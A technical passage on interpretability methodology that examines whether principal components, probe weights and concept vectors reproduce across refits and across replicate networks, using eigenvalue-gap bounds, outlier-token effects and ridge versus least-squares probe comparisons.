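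Dividing by √45 was valid for the readout's chance level because, for completely random directions, pairs that share a network are uncorrelated. That calculation tests only whether there is any agreement at all, so an error bar on the amount of agreement requires resampling networks.

Comparing every replicate with one reference network doesn't solve the problem. If the reference is the unusual one, all nine comparisons will be low.

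A simpler question is how often a new replicate would have the direction at all. Suppose a researcher chooses a direction and a criterion for detecting it before testing ten replicates, and all ten meet the criterion. If a fraction p of all training runs would fail, the probability of ten successes is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p = 0.26. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 26%. If the direction came from one of the ten networks, only the other nine can test it, and the bound rises to 28%.

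| Replicates, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Two failures in ten would raise the upper bound to 51%. These bounds apply only to further replicates. Three or four seeds can show that a direction varies, but they are weak evidence that it almost always reappears.

### From results to a verdict

The first step is to compare the refits. If refits of a single direction disagree, the next step is to check whether they span the same small subspace, as principal components with nearly equal variances often do.

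The cutoffs below are suggestions, and a researcher should choose them before seeing the results. The refit cutoff of 0.8 comes from the study of moral knowledge, which used it for resampled probes. Agreement between networks should also exceed the agreement found with shuffled inputs. If the claim is about what training produced, it should exceed the agreement found with untrained networks too. Even a canonical direction may play no part in the network's computation, and testing whether it does requires an intervention.

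| Refit agreement | Corrected agreement between networks | Agreement between small subspaces | Verdict | In the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Above 0.9 in nearly every pair | Not needed | Canonical direction | First PC |
| High for the subspace, though single vectors may vary | Below 0.9 for single vectors | High, and far above m/d | Canonical subspace | Probe, if its subspaces match |
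| Above 0.8 | Well below 0.9, even if above chance | Low | Seed-dependent direction | Readout, and the probe if its subspaces don't match |
| Low for both vectors and subspaces | Too uncertain to interpret | Too uncertain to interpret | Unreliable fit | None |

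## Principal components across replicate networks

In the invented audit, only the first PC qualified as canonical. Whether a real PC qualifies depends mostly on how unevenly the variance of the activations is spread across directions. In some layers, one direction has so much more variance than the rest that retraining could hardly change it. In others, a small change in the variances can make a different direction the first PC.

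### What determines a principal component

For a linear layer h = Wx, the activations have covariance WΣWᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the inputs, so the principal components depend on both the inputs and the weights.

In an untrained network, the PCs of the activations depend mostly on the inputs. Suppose the entries of W are independent random draws, suitably scaled, and the layer is much wider than the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. Then W nearly preserves lengths and angles. If v is the top PC of the inputs, the top PC of the activations is close to Wv, and each input has nearly the same score on both PCs. After alignment, this PC therefore matches almost perfectly between two untrained networks.

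Training can amplify other directions. In the minimum weight-norm solutions described earlier, W₁ = R√S Vᵀ, so the hidden layer has covariance RSRᵀ when the inputs are whitened. The variance of each hidden PC is then a singular value of the learned map. Whitened inputs have equal variance in every direction, so any difference between the hidden PC variances comes from the task.

The hidden PCs of a linear autoencoder, which reconstructs its inputs through a narrow hidden layer, may or may not match across replicates. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), all the best solutions on one sample share a single subspace, and the training procedure determines an invertible map within it. If that map is a rotation, every replicate's hidden PCs are the leading PCs of the data. If it stretches the subspace differently in each replicate, the hidden PCs can differ even though the layer contains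 the same information.

### How far a PC can turn

Suppose one network's activations have covariance C and, after alignment by a rotation, a replicate's have covariance C + E on the same inputs. The size of E, written ‖E‖, is the largest amount by which it changes the variance along any direction. The gap is the distance from the PC's eigenvalue to the nearest neighbouring eigenvalue. The Davis–Kahan theorem, from 1970, limits the angle θ between the two networks' versions of the PC. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved it in the form

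sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gap.

The classical version defines the gap using eigenvalues from both matrices, whereas this version uses eigenvalues from only one. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) compares the gap to signal strength and ‖E‖ to noise size.

With eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and a change of size 0.3, the bound on the sine of the angle is 0.6/3 = 0.2, so the PC can turn by at most about 11.5°. This bound is loose, since in two dimensions the worst possible change of that size turns the PC by only 5.8°. With eigenvalues of 1.2 and 1.0, the same change gives a bound of 0.6/0.2 = 3. A sine never exceeds 1, so the theorem doesn't constrain the direction in this case.

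What happens in the second case depends on the kind of change. Each of the changes below has size 0.3.

| Change to two units with variances 1.2 and 1.0 | New eigenvalues | First PC turns by |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the first variance by 0.3 | 1.5 and 1.0 | 0° |
| Add a covariance of 0.3 between the units | 1.42 and 0.78 | 36° |
| Lower the first variance by 0.3 and raise the second by 0.3 | 1.3 and 0.9 | 90° |

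A small change E to the covariance matrix turns the first PC v₁ towards the second PC v₂ by about v₂ᵀEv₁/(λ₁ − λ₂) radians, where λ₁ and λ₂ are their eigenvalues. This angle depends on E only through the covariance E creates between the two directions, which is usually much smaller for a random E than in the worst case. *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition* (Tran and Vu, 2025) proves a bound that works with smaller eigenvalue gaps when the change is uncorrelated with the original matrix.

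### PCs that swap or mix

In the last row of the table, the two directions are the same but have exchanged ranks. In the middle row, they have mixed, so neither new PC matches either old one. In both cases, the two PCs still span the same plane.

The theorem also covers such blocks of PCs. For a block of m components, Yu and colleagues show that the square root of the summed squared sines of the principal angles is at most 2√m·‖E‖/gap, where the gap is now the distance from the block's eigenvalues to the nearest eigenvalue outside it. Suppose a layer has eigenvalues of 4.2, 4.0 and 1.0, and E has size 0.3. The first PC has a gap of 0.2 and could turn by 90°. The plane of the first two PCs has a gap of 3, which gives a bound of 0.28, so neither principal angle can exceed about 16.4°.

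Comparing PCs by rank is therefore risky. If the first PC of one network matches the second PC of another, the cosine between the two networks' first PCs will be near zero. Matching PCs by direction handles swaps, and comparing blocks of PCs that end at a large eigenvalue gap handles both swaps and mixing.

The large gap may come after two components in one network and after three in another. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses a score that can compare subspaces of different dimensions. If the columns of V and V′ are orthonormal bases with m and m′ vectors, the score is twice the sum of the squared entries of VᵀV′, divided by m + m′. Flipping signs, reordering the vectors or rotating them within a block doesn't change the score. A plane inside a three-dimensional block scores 0.8. The paper computes the score for 45 pairs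 of seeds, using subspaces of sensitive directions in models of brain activity, but it applies equally well to PCs.

### Centring, scaling and outlier units

Preprocessing choices can affect the principal components more than the seed does. Without centring, PCA uses C + μμᵀ instead of the covariance matrix C, where μ is the mean activation. Suppose two independent units have variances of 4 and 1 and means of 0 and 5. The diagonal entries become 4 and 26, and the leading direction changes from the first unit to the second. In a ReLU layer, the uncentred first PC often points roughly towards the mean, so even unrelated networks can seem to share it.

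Researchers also often divide each unit by its standard deviation, as Harley and colleagues did before their PCA. This rescaling can change the direction of the first PC, as an earlier example showed, and it can also remove the gap. The two units with variances of 4 and 1 would both have a variance of 1 after rescaling, so every direction in the plane would be an equally good first PC.

Outliers, by contrast, can create a huge gap. A unit that is 0 on 99 tokens out of 100 and 100 on the remaining one has a variance of 99. If the other 63 units in the layer have a variance of 1 each, this unit alone accounts for 61% of the total variance.

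Many language models have units like this. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied unusually large values in a few units at a few token positions. They computed the first PC's share of the variance on Wikipedia text, then refitted the PCA without the first token of each text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
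| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, one token per text accounts for nearly all of the first PC's dominance. The tokenizer's settings also matter. When Delisle and Tan stopped the tokenizer from adding its start-of-text marker to Llama's inputs, the first PC still accounted for 91.3% of the variance after they removed the first position.

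A first PC of this kind can be extremely stable and still carry little information about the text. In GPT-2, a regression on its score explained 5.7% of the variance in how uncertain the model's predictions were and none in token frequency. Regressions on the whole activation explained 64.9% and 93.8%, respectively.

### New inputs and new seeds

Researchers sometimes check a PC by recomputing it on another sample of inputs. The first-order formula above gives the size of the change to expect. With N independent, normally distributed activations, the sample covariance between two PCs has a standard deviation of √(λ₁λ₂/N). Sampling error therefore turns one PC towards the other by about

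√(λ₁λ₂/N) / (λ₁ − λ₂) radians.

With 1,000 inputs, this angle is 1.2° for eigenvalues of 4 and 1 and 9.9° for eigenvalues of 1.2 and 1.0. With 100,000 inputs, the second angle falls to 1.0°. Enough data will determine any PC of a given network unless its variance exactly equals another's.

Collecting more inputs can't remove a difference between networks. Suppose one seed produces variances of 1.2 and 1.0 along two matched directions, and another seed produces 1.0 and 1.2. The first PCs of the two networks are then perpendicular, even though each is stable when the inputs are resampled.

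Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, varied both the inputs and the model seed. However, they computed PCs from susceptibilities rather than activations, so the PCs aren't directions in a hidden space. To obtain a susceptibility, they sampled small changes to the weights of one attention head and recorded how the network's overall loss and its loss on one particular token varied together. They then subtracted each head's average. A negative result suggests that the head helps to predict that token, and a positive result suggests that the head suppresses it.

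The network was a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight attention heads per layer. For each layer, Baker and colleagues built a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several text datasets. They standardised the columns and ran PCA. The first PC explained 95.34% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14% in the second, and it weighted all heads about equally. The second PC explained 1.83% and 0.39%. It gave positive weights to the heads of the induction circuit, which continues sequences that have appeared earlier in the text, and negative weights to the other heads.

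This division appeared in all four networks trained from different seeds, even though the circuit occupied different heads. In the second layer, the induction heads were heads 6 and 7 in one network, head 0 in another, head 6 in the third, and heads 1 and 3 in the fourth.

Some of this agreement was unavoidable. When the first PC weights all heads equally, the second must have both positive and negative weights to be perpendicular to it, so it always divides the heads into two groups. But there are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, and if all were equally likely, the second PC would be very unlikely to separate exactly the induction heads from the rest in four networks. It separates heads by the same role in each network, which is a weaker form of agreement than having the same vector. Baker and colleagues plot the weights but don't report cosines.

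For the original network, they also repeated the PCA on ten independent draws of 20,000 tokens per dataset, and judged the variation small enough to support their interpretations. The Davis–Kahan bound could not have guaranteed such small variation. In the second layer, the second and third PCs explain 0.39% and 0.11% of the variance, so a change equal to 0.14% of the total would make the bound useless. A small gap is therefore a reason to test whether a PC is stable, and some PCs with small gaps are stable when tested.

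### Comparisons with untrained networks

The largest early study of this kind was *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, from 2019. It trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks, using 30 seeds for each of 96 combinations of architecture, activation function, size and regularisation. In one task, the networks had to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, of each of three inputs. In every architecture, the hidden states plotted on their leading PCs roughly formed the corners of a cube, one for each of the eight possible combinations of remembered values.

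A more exact comparison found differences between the networks. It used the PCs that held about 95% of each network's variance and the linear maps that best correlated them across networks. The networks clustered by architecture and by activation function, while the arrangement of their fixed points varied much less. In another task, adding up one of two noisy inputs, some untrained networks resembled a trained network more than trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other. The study is good evidence that architecture affects hidden geometry, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, so it can't show how much PCs vary between replicates.

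In a more recent control for activation PCs, Delisle and Tan compared a trained Pythia-160M with three untrained copies, each with a different seed, on the same inputs. The table shows the share of variance at some layers, rounded to one decimal place.

| Activations | First PC, untrained copies | First PC, trained | Second PC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4.5–4.9% | 5.0% | 4.4% |
| Layer 0 | 4.4–4.6% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
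| Layer 2 | 3.9–5.0% | 59.4% | 2.5% |
| Layer 4 | 3.8–4.6% | 93.3% | 0.7% |
| Layer 10 | 4.0–4.5% | 45.4% | 8.0% |
| After the final normalisation | 3.9–4.1% | 6.0% | 2.2% |

Training must have created the dominant PC in the middle layers, because the inputs and architecture alone don't produce it. The gap between the first and second eigenvalues is also large there. At layer 4, two replicates' covariances could differ by 5% of the total variance and their first PCs would still be within 6.2° of each other after alignment. At the embedding, a difference of 0.3% would leave the first PC unconstrained.

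These figures come from one trained network, so they make agreement between seeds at layer 4 plausible but don't demonstrate it. Kornblith and colleagues' observation that separately trained networks have similar large PCs also makes such agreement plausible. One could test it directly by correlating the first PC's scores for all 45 pairs of the ten networks of one size in *PolyPythias* (2025), then repeating the test without the outlier tokens. Without the second step, a high correlation might mean only that the same tokens are outliers in every network.

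### When to trust a PC over a task-specific direction

A principal component (PC) is more likely to reappear across replicates than a probe or readout direction when its eigenvalue gap is large compared with the differences between replicates, a rotation is enough to align the networks, and the PC doesn't depend on a few outlier tokens. Estimating a PC requires no labels, so researchers can usually use far more data than they could for a probe. A PC also lies where the activations vary most, whereas a probe's weights can be mostly noise along directions with little variance.

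This advantage applies mainly to the leading PCs. Later eigenvalues are often close together, so the twentieth PC, for example, may be an arbitrary mixture of its neighbours. A probe for a variable that the network represents strongly could easily be more stable than such a PC.

A PC can be stable across seeds without being relevant to the task. In the image classifier that Harley and colleagues studied, two or three PCs were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy in the last three blocks, so the leading PCs in those blocks carried information about the classes. But a network's output weights can lie mostly outside its leading PCs, and a task-specific direction is then the better choice even if it varies more between seeds.

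If untrained replicates share the same PC, or if the PCs of the inputs predict its scores, then its stability merely reflects the statistics of the inputs. Replicates trained on shuffled labels are also a useful control, because training can amplify structure in the inputs even when the network doesn't learn the task.

Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, trained networks with 64 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits and measured how small changes to the initial weights affected the final ones. Training left such changes almost untouched along about 3,000 of the 4,810 dimensions of weight space. The subspaces of these dimensions overlapped between seeds far more than random subspaces of the same size. They also overlapped strongly when one network trained on shuffled labels, but the subspace almost disappeared when white noise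 replaced the images. Its stability therefore came from the images rather than the task of telling digits apart. Although these directions are in weight space, a principal component could recur across seeds for the same reason.

A PC can also pass the untrained control and still mostly track something simple, such as token position. The first PC of Pythia-160M's middle layers arises only through training. When Delisle and Tan fixed its score at the overall average, the model's loss rose from 3.975 to 4.198. When they instead used the average score for each token position, the loss rose only to 4.054, so position alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the original increase.

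## Probe weights across refits and replicate networks

Probes are trained to predict the variable a researcher cares about, whereas a principal component can be very stable and still have little to do with that variable. But two probes that predict the variable equally well can point in very different directions, even on the same trained network.

### How a probe weights each principal component

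A ridge probe minimises its squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of its squared weights. Emneby and colleagues derive these weights one principal component at a time. Let z_i be an activation's score on component i and let f be the target, both with their means subtracted. Over n examples, the probe minimises

Σ(w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d − f)² + λ(w₁² + … + w_d²).

Scores on different components are uncorrelated, so the cross terms add up to zero and we can find each weight separately. Setting the derivative with respect to w_i to zero gives w_i(Σz_i² + λ) = Σz_i f, and dividing by n gives

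w_i = cov_i / (var_i + λ/n),

where var_i is the variance along component i and cov_i is the component's covariance with the target. Setting λ to 0 gives the least-squares probe.

Least squares divides a direction's covariance with the target by the direction's variance, so a quiet direction (one with little variance) can get a large weight from a tiny covariance that arose by chance. Suppose the scores on a direction have standard deviation σ_v, the target has standard deviation σ_f, and the two are unrelated. In a sample of n examples, their covariance will be about σ_vσ_f/√n in size. Dividing by σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as the direction gets quieter. With a ridge penalty λ, the weight can't exceed n·|cov|/λ, so it shrinks as the direction gets quieter.

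For example, suppose a probe has 100 training examples and a target with variance 1. A loud direction has variance 4 and covariance 1.6 with the target, so it explains 64% of the target's variance. The unexplained part of the target has a standard deviation of 0.6. A quiet direction has variance 0.0001 and no real relation to the target, so its chance covariance with the unexplained part is typically about 0.01 × 0.6/√100 = 0.0006. It might be 0.0006 in one sample and −0.0006 in another.

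| Probe | Weights in the two samples | Variance explained on new inputs | Cosine between the refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.4, 6) and (0.4, −6) | 63.6% | −0.99 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | (0.399, 0.059) and (0.399, −0.059) | 64.0% | 0.96 |
| Ridge, very large λ | Proportional to (1.6, 0.0006) and (1.6, −0.0006) | 64.0% after rescaling | 1.00 |

The two least-squares probes point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.99), but they are equally accurate and their scores on new inputs correlate at 0.99. Their weights are largest along a direction in which the inputs vary little, so that direction barely affects the scores. A covariance-weighted cosine would be 0.99.

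As λ grows, the ridge weights become proportional to the covariances with the target. For a two-class label, this is the direction of the difference between the class means, so increasing λ moves the weights from the least-squares direction toward the mean difference. A high-variance direction that has no covariance with the target gets no weight at any λ, so ridge regression doesn't become PCA.

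### Accurate probes with no effect on the output

Emneby and colleagues compared least-squares and ridge probes with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions along which interventions change the network's output as intended. They measured probe loss, the mean squared error in predicting the variable from the activations, and intervention loss, the mean squared error in the network's output after an intervention.

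Their first network was the small transformer described at the start, trained on a three-state process called Mess3. The probe predicts the probabilities of the three hidden states. To intervene, the researchers shifted an activation so that the probe predicted a chosen set of probabilities, then compared the network's next-symbol prediction with the correct one for that set. They used 496 such sets and three starting points. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, the probe's weight vectors span a plane, and the table gives the larger principal angle between planes.

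The second network was Llama-2-7B, a language model with 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream. The target was the birth year of people born between 1900 and 1999. The researchers recorded activations at layer 8 for 8,000 prompts, each with a person's name followed by "was born in 19". To intervene on a direction, they replaced one person's score on it with another person's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its predicted decade for the first person should change to the second person's.

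| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
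| | DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

The least-squares probes predicted best but had almost no effect on the output. On Llama-2-7B, their intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probes had similar effects to DAS and pointed in similar directions, although fitting them used no interventions. The researchers used interventions only to choose λ from about a dozen values. Choosing λ by probe loss on the training data would always have favoured the smallest penalty.

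Ordinary overfitting seems to explain the Llama result. When Emneby and colleagues trained the least-squares probe on 80% of the prompts, its loss was 0.05 on those prompts and 0.38 on the rest, a ratio of 7.6. With 4,096 weights and 6,400 examples, the textbook formula for normally distributed data predicts a ratio of about 7.7. A refit on new prompts would therefore change the vector a good deal, and the higher loss on held-out prompts is a sign of this instability.

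There was no such warning on the Mess3 transformer. The least-squares probe's held-out loss was 0.00043, against 0.0049 for the ridge probe, so the probe that didn't work had the better held-out accuracy. The main fit also had no sampling error, so refitting would return the same vector. A single principal component accounts for 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight, and its variance, about 10⁻¹⁸, is small enough to be rounding error. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which leaves one direction with no real variance, and this component may be that direction. If so, software that discards near-zero components would have returned a quite different probe. But the rest of the weight was no more useful. When the researchers restricted DAS to the seven components with over 99.9% of the squared weight, it found no direction that affected the output.

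The ridge probe doesn't succeed simply by following the variance. In Llama-2-7B, it gives little weight to the first PC, whose variance of 25,570 is about 6,700 times that along the ridge direction. Ridge regression removes one cause of failure, but the best ridge probe still left about half of the original intervention loss on Llama-2-7B. The study used one trained network of each kind, so it doesn't show whether ridge directions recur across seeds. Because DAS starts from random values, refitting it several times would show how much of the remaining 26° is noise in DAS itself.

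### Weights and activation patterns

Large weights on uninformative directions are a familiar problem in brain imaging. Emneby and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues, which showed that a decoder can put a large weight on a channel that carries no signal. Such a channel can help cancel noise, as the second unit does in the two-unit example at the start. The weights describe how to extract a variable from the activations. They differ from the activation pattern, which is how the activations change with the variable.

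The ridge formula shows why the pattern is steadier. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix multiplies each w_i by var_i. For a least-squares probe, this cancels the division by a small variance that made the weights unstable, leaving a pattern of cov_i on each component. In the numerical example, the patterns from the two samples are (1.6, 0.0006) and (1.6, −0.0006). Their cosine is 1.00, while the cosine between the weights is −0.99.

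Mehrafarin and Konstas compared weights and patterns for 150 logistic probes, covering 25 reasoning tasks, three layers and two language models. They recorded hidden states while a model reasoned step by step, then inserted each state into a second run where the model had to answer immediately. The probes predict which insertions lead to a correct answer. The median cosine between a probe's pattern and the class-mean difference was 0.99 for both models, but the median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

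We can learn little about the networks from the figure of 0.99. The match is exact for unpenalised least squares, as noted earlier, so one would expect a small departure for these probes, which were logistic and penalised. The low cosines are more informative, because they correspond to angles of about 73° and 77°, which means the weights point far from the direction in which the two classes differ.

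Patterns have a weakness too, because they include everything that varies with the label. If the positive examples are longer texts, the pattern will point partly along the length direction in every refit. The probe's weights can subtract such a confound if another part of the layer tracks it.

### How much refits differ

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) refitted probes on a recurrent network that solves puzzles. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) refitted probes on image, text and tabular models. The table compares their results with two others. All four results come from refitting probes on a fixed network, so none of them measures the effect of retraining the network.

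| Study | Network | What changed between fits | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | Fixed | Training questions, with three-quarters shared | 0.82 and 0.84 for weights, 0.99 for patterns |
| *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* | Fixed | Training pairs, resampled with replacement | 0.74 to 0.80 in layers 0–5, mostly above 0.80 in layers 6–15 |
| Rodrigues and Kang | Fixed | Probe seed and, at least for mazes, the data split | About 0.71 for Sudoku, 0.02 to 0.85 for mazes |
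| Wenkmann and Garreau | Fixed | Random comparison examples | Variance falls roughly as 1/N |

These cosines are hard to compare because the refits share different amounts of data. Mehrafarin and Konstas split each task's questions into five parts and trained five versions of each probe, each leaving out a different part. The table gives the median cosine for the least similar pair of versions. Any two versions share three-quarters of their training questions, so they also share much of their sampling error. Even weights that were entirely sampling error would have a cosine of about 0.75. By the same reasoning, a cosine of 0.82 between these versions corresponds to only about 0.3 between probes fitted on separate questions, while the patterns' 0.99 corresponds to about 0.96. This rough estimate suggests that the weights are much less stable than they appear from the cosine of 0.82. Accuracy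 hardly varied, with a median standard deviation in AUROC of 0.011 across the five parts.

The bootstrap in the study of moral knowledge has a similar problem. Each probe learns from 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, in 2,048 dimensions. A resample contains about 20 distinct pairs, all of which are in the full set. Even if each pair pulled the probe in an unrelated random direction, the cosine between a resampled probe and the full one would be about 0.71 for a probe that averages over pairs, or 0.80 for one that is unaffected by repeated pairs. The figures for layers 0–5 are therefore no higher than noise could produce, and the study's stability threshold of 0.8 is too lenient for this design. Fitting one probe on 16 pairs and another on the remaining 16 would be a fairer test.

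The moral directions do contain some signal, however. Each probe reached 100% accuracy on held-out sentences in at least one layer, though there were only 16 test sentences per concept. Probes for the six moral concepts, each fitted on its own sentences, also had a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.26 in the later layers, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and sentiment. Sampling error in separate sets of sentences wouldn't produce this difference.

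The same study found that the probe's own seed affected the mean cosine between the moral directions, which it tracked over 37 checkpoints from a language model's training. In a run without a fixed probe seed, the cosine switched between about 0.38 and 0.28, with spikes at multiples of 5,000 steps. Fixing the seed removed these jumps and didn't change the accuracy curve, which was already smooth. Many weight vectors can separate so few sentences, so the fitted one depends on where the optimiser starts. A fixed seed makes the result repeatable, but averaging over several seeds would also show how much the result depends on the seed.

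### Probes on a puzzle-solving network

Rodrigues and Kang studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network of 27 million parameters that repeatedly updates a high-level and a low-level state, each with 512 dimensions. Their Sudoku probes predict whether a digit breaks the rules in its row, column or box. After the final update, the probes were about 88% accurate, and accuracy varied by less than one percentage point across five probe seeds. But the agreement between seeds on the direction for the same target was only about 0.71.

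Within one seed, the row, column and box directions agreed with one another at about 0.95. Rodrigues and Kang take this as a sign that the three probes share a direction for rule violations. The probes probably do overlap, since a wrong digit often breaks several rules at once. But if their fitting errors were independent, we wouldn't expect agreement between two targets to exceed the refit ceiling of 0.71, so the probes must also share errors, presumably because they were trained on the same cells. Comparing the row probe from one seed with the column probe from another would show how much of the 0.95 remains.

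Agreement varied much more in the maze task.

| Property of a maze cell | Accuracy, high-level state | Agreement, high-level state | Agreement, low-level state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 100.0% | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| On the best path | 98.6% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Corner on a path | 81.0% | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Junction | 77.8% | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Near the goal | 84.9% | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Dead end | 83.5% | 0.02 | 0.22 |

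In 512 dimensions, unrelated directions have an average absolute cosine of 0.035, so the high-level directions for junctions, dead ends and nearness to the goal barely recur. The low-level state gives a reproducible direction for corners and junctions, so the instability doesn't depend on the variable alone. At most 61 of a maze's 900 cells can be "near" the goal, which the study defines as within five steps, so always answering "no" would be right for at least 93% of all cells. The 84.9% accuracy for nearness is therefore impressive only if the test cells were balanced between the two classes. Some of these directions may be unstable because the probes had little to predict from.

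### How stability improves with more data

A concept activation vector is the weight vector of a probe that separates examples of a concept, such as striped images, from N randomly chosen examples. Wenkmann and Garreau kept the network and concept examples fixed and redrew the random examples. For penalised logistic regression, they prove that the difference between the vector and its limit, multiplied by √N, approaches a normal distribution with a fixed covariance as N grows. The vector's variance, summed over all dimensions, therefore falls in proportion to 1/N. They assume that the vector converges to a limit and prove only the rate.

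They then varied N from 10 to 300, fitted 50 vectors at each value and repeated the whole procedure ten times. For three concepts in the image classifier ResNet-50, they fitted the curve a/N + b to the average variance. Here b is any variance that more random examples can't remove, which the theorem implies should be zero. The variance fell roughly as 1/N for every type of data and every fitting method they tried.

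A cosine is easier to interpret than a variance. If the limiting vector has squared length L² and the variance is a/N for N random examples, two refits will have a cosine of about L²/(L² + a/N). If refits on 50 examples have a cosine of 0.50, the cosine should rise to about 0.91 with 500 examples and 0.99 with 5,000.

This applies only to the random examples. A typical concept in the image dataset that Wenkmann and Garreau used has about 50 examples, and a different 50 could give a different limit. With the mean difference, the variance from the concept examples is proportional to 1/50 and the variance from the random ones to 1/N. If both kinds of example are equally spread out, increasing N from 300 to infinity removes only about 14% of the total variance, and collecting more concept examples would reduce the variance far more.

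Conclusions drawn from a stable vector can still be unstable. Researchers often use a concept vector to compute a TCAV score, the fraction of a class's examples for which moving along the vector would raise the class's output. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of this score stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to examples whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a very small change in the vector can flip its sign. Averaging the scores from several independently fitted vectors reduces the variance.

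### Choosing a fitting method

| Method | What determines the direction | Effect of the probe's seed | Effect of a new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Covariance with the target divided by variance | None if examples outnumber dimensions | Large in quiet directions |
| Ridge | The same, with λ/n added to each variance | None, since there is always one solution | Small if λ/n is well above the quiet variances |
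| Logistic regression | Mostly the examples near the class boundary | None with a penalty and full convergence | Large in quiet directions unless the penalty is strong |
| Mean difference | The two class means | None, since nothing needs training | Falls in proportion to the number of examples |

Logistic regression without a penalty needs the most care. If a hyperplane separates the training classes perfectly, the loss keeps falling as the weight vector gets longer, so it has no minimum and the probe's direction depends on when training stops. The training classes for the moral-concept probes are probably separable in this way.

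Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the mean difference for a stable vector, because it had the lowest variance for any given computing time in their tabular experiments. They also report that different methods gave very similar vectors, which seems to conflict with the cosines of 0.23 and 0.30 that Mehrafarin and Konstas found. Strong penalties could explain the similarity, because they push the weights towards the mean difference. Even so, the methods may not be interchangeable. The mean difference does not cancel noise, so it may predict the variable less accurately than a well-tuned ridge probe.

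Another option is to fit the probe only within the leading principal components. Huang (2025), in *Spectral Identifiability for Interpretable Probe Geometry*, gives a test for when this is safe. The leading subspace is stable if the error in estimating the activations' second-moment matrix is smaller than the eigenvalue gap below the subspace. This is essentially the Davis–Kahan bound from the previous section, extended to the probe's classification errors. Huang notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the experiments use only synthetic data. The matrix contains no label information, although Huang describes it as capturing the directions relevant to the task. The test can therefore show that the leading components are well estimated, but not that the variable lies in them. In Llama-2-7B, the useful birth-year direction was nearly perpendicular to the first principal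 component.

### From refits to replicate networks

Retraining the network can change a probe's direction even when refitting the probe within the same network does not. In the earlier numerical example, suppose the quiet direction's true covariance is 0.0006 in one network and −0.0006 in a replicate. With unlimited data, refits within each network would agree perfectly, but the two networks' least-squares probes would have a cosine of −0.99. The probe direction would count as seed-dependent by the earlier criteria, even though both networks represent the variable along the same loud direction and their patterns would have a cosine of 1.00.

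The least-squares probe on the Mess3 transformer could behave like this. Its refits agree by construction, but a covariance close to rounding error is unlikely to recur in another training run. Retraining such a small transformer takes little computing power, so one could test this by comparing the planes of the least-squares and ridge probes across a few dozen seeds. The ridge planes should agree much better.

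Procrustes alignment adds to the problem because it is least reliable in the low-variance directions, where least-squares probes often have most of their weight. A low cosine alone therefore doesn't show that two networks' least-squares probes really differ, since noise in the fit or alignment error could also cause it. Comparing the probes' patterns avoids much of this problem, and patterns also follow the same transformation rule as mean differences under any invertible map. Comparing weights is more meaningful when the same ridge penalty, chosen in advance, is used for every network and the activations have a common scale.

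### Whether to discard an unstable probe

The case for discarding unstable probes is that researchers often draw conclusions from a probe's vector, not just its accuracy. They measure angles between concepts, remove the direction from the activations or add it to steer the model. If a refit gives a different vector, those results may depend on the particular sample. Emneby and colleagues trace a related argument from causal inference to a 2016 paper by Peters and colleagues. If a regression's weights change between settings, they can't be the weights of the underlying causal process.

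A network may represent a variable redundantly, so that several directions predict it equally well. Suppose two hidden units each equal the target plus independent noise, with variances of 1 for the target and 0.01 for the noise. Each unit alone explains 99.0% of the target's variance, and their average explains 99.5%. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are therefore equally good predictors, even though they are perpendicular. An unstable probe could be switching between equally good directions like these.

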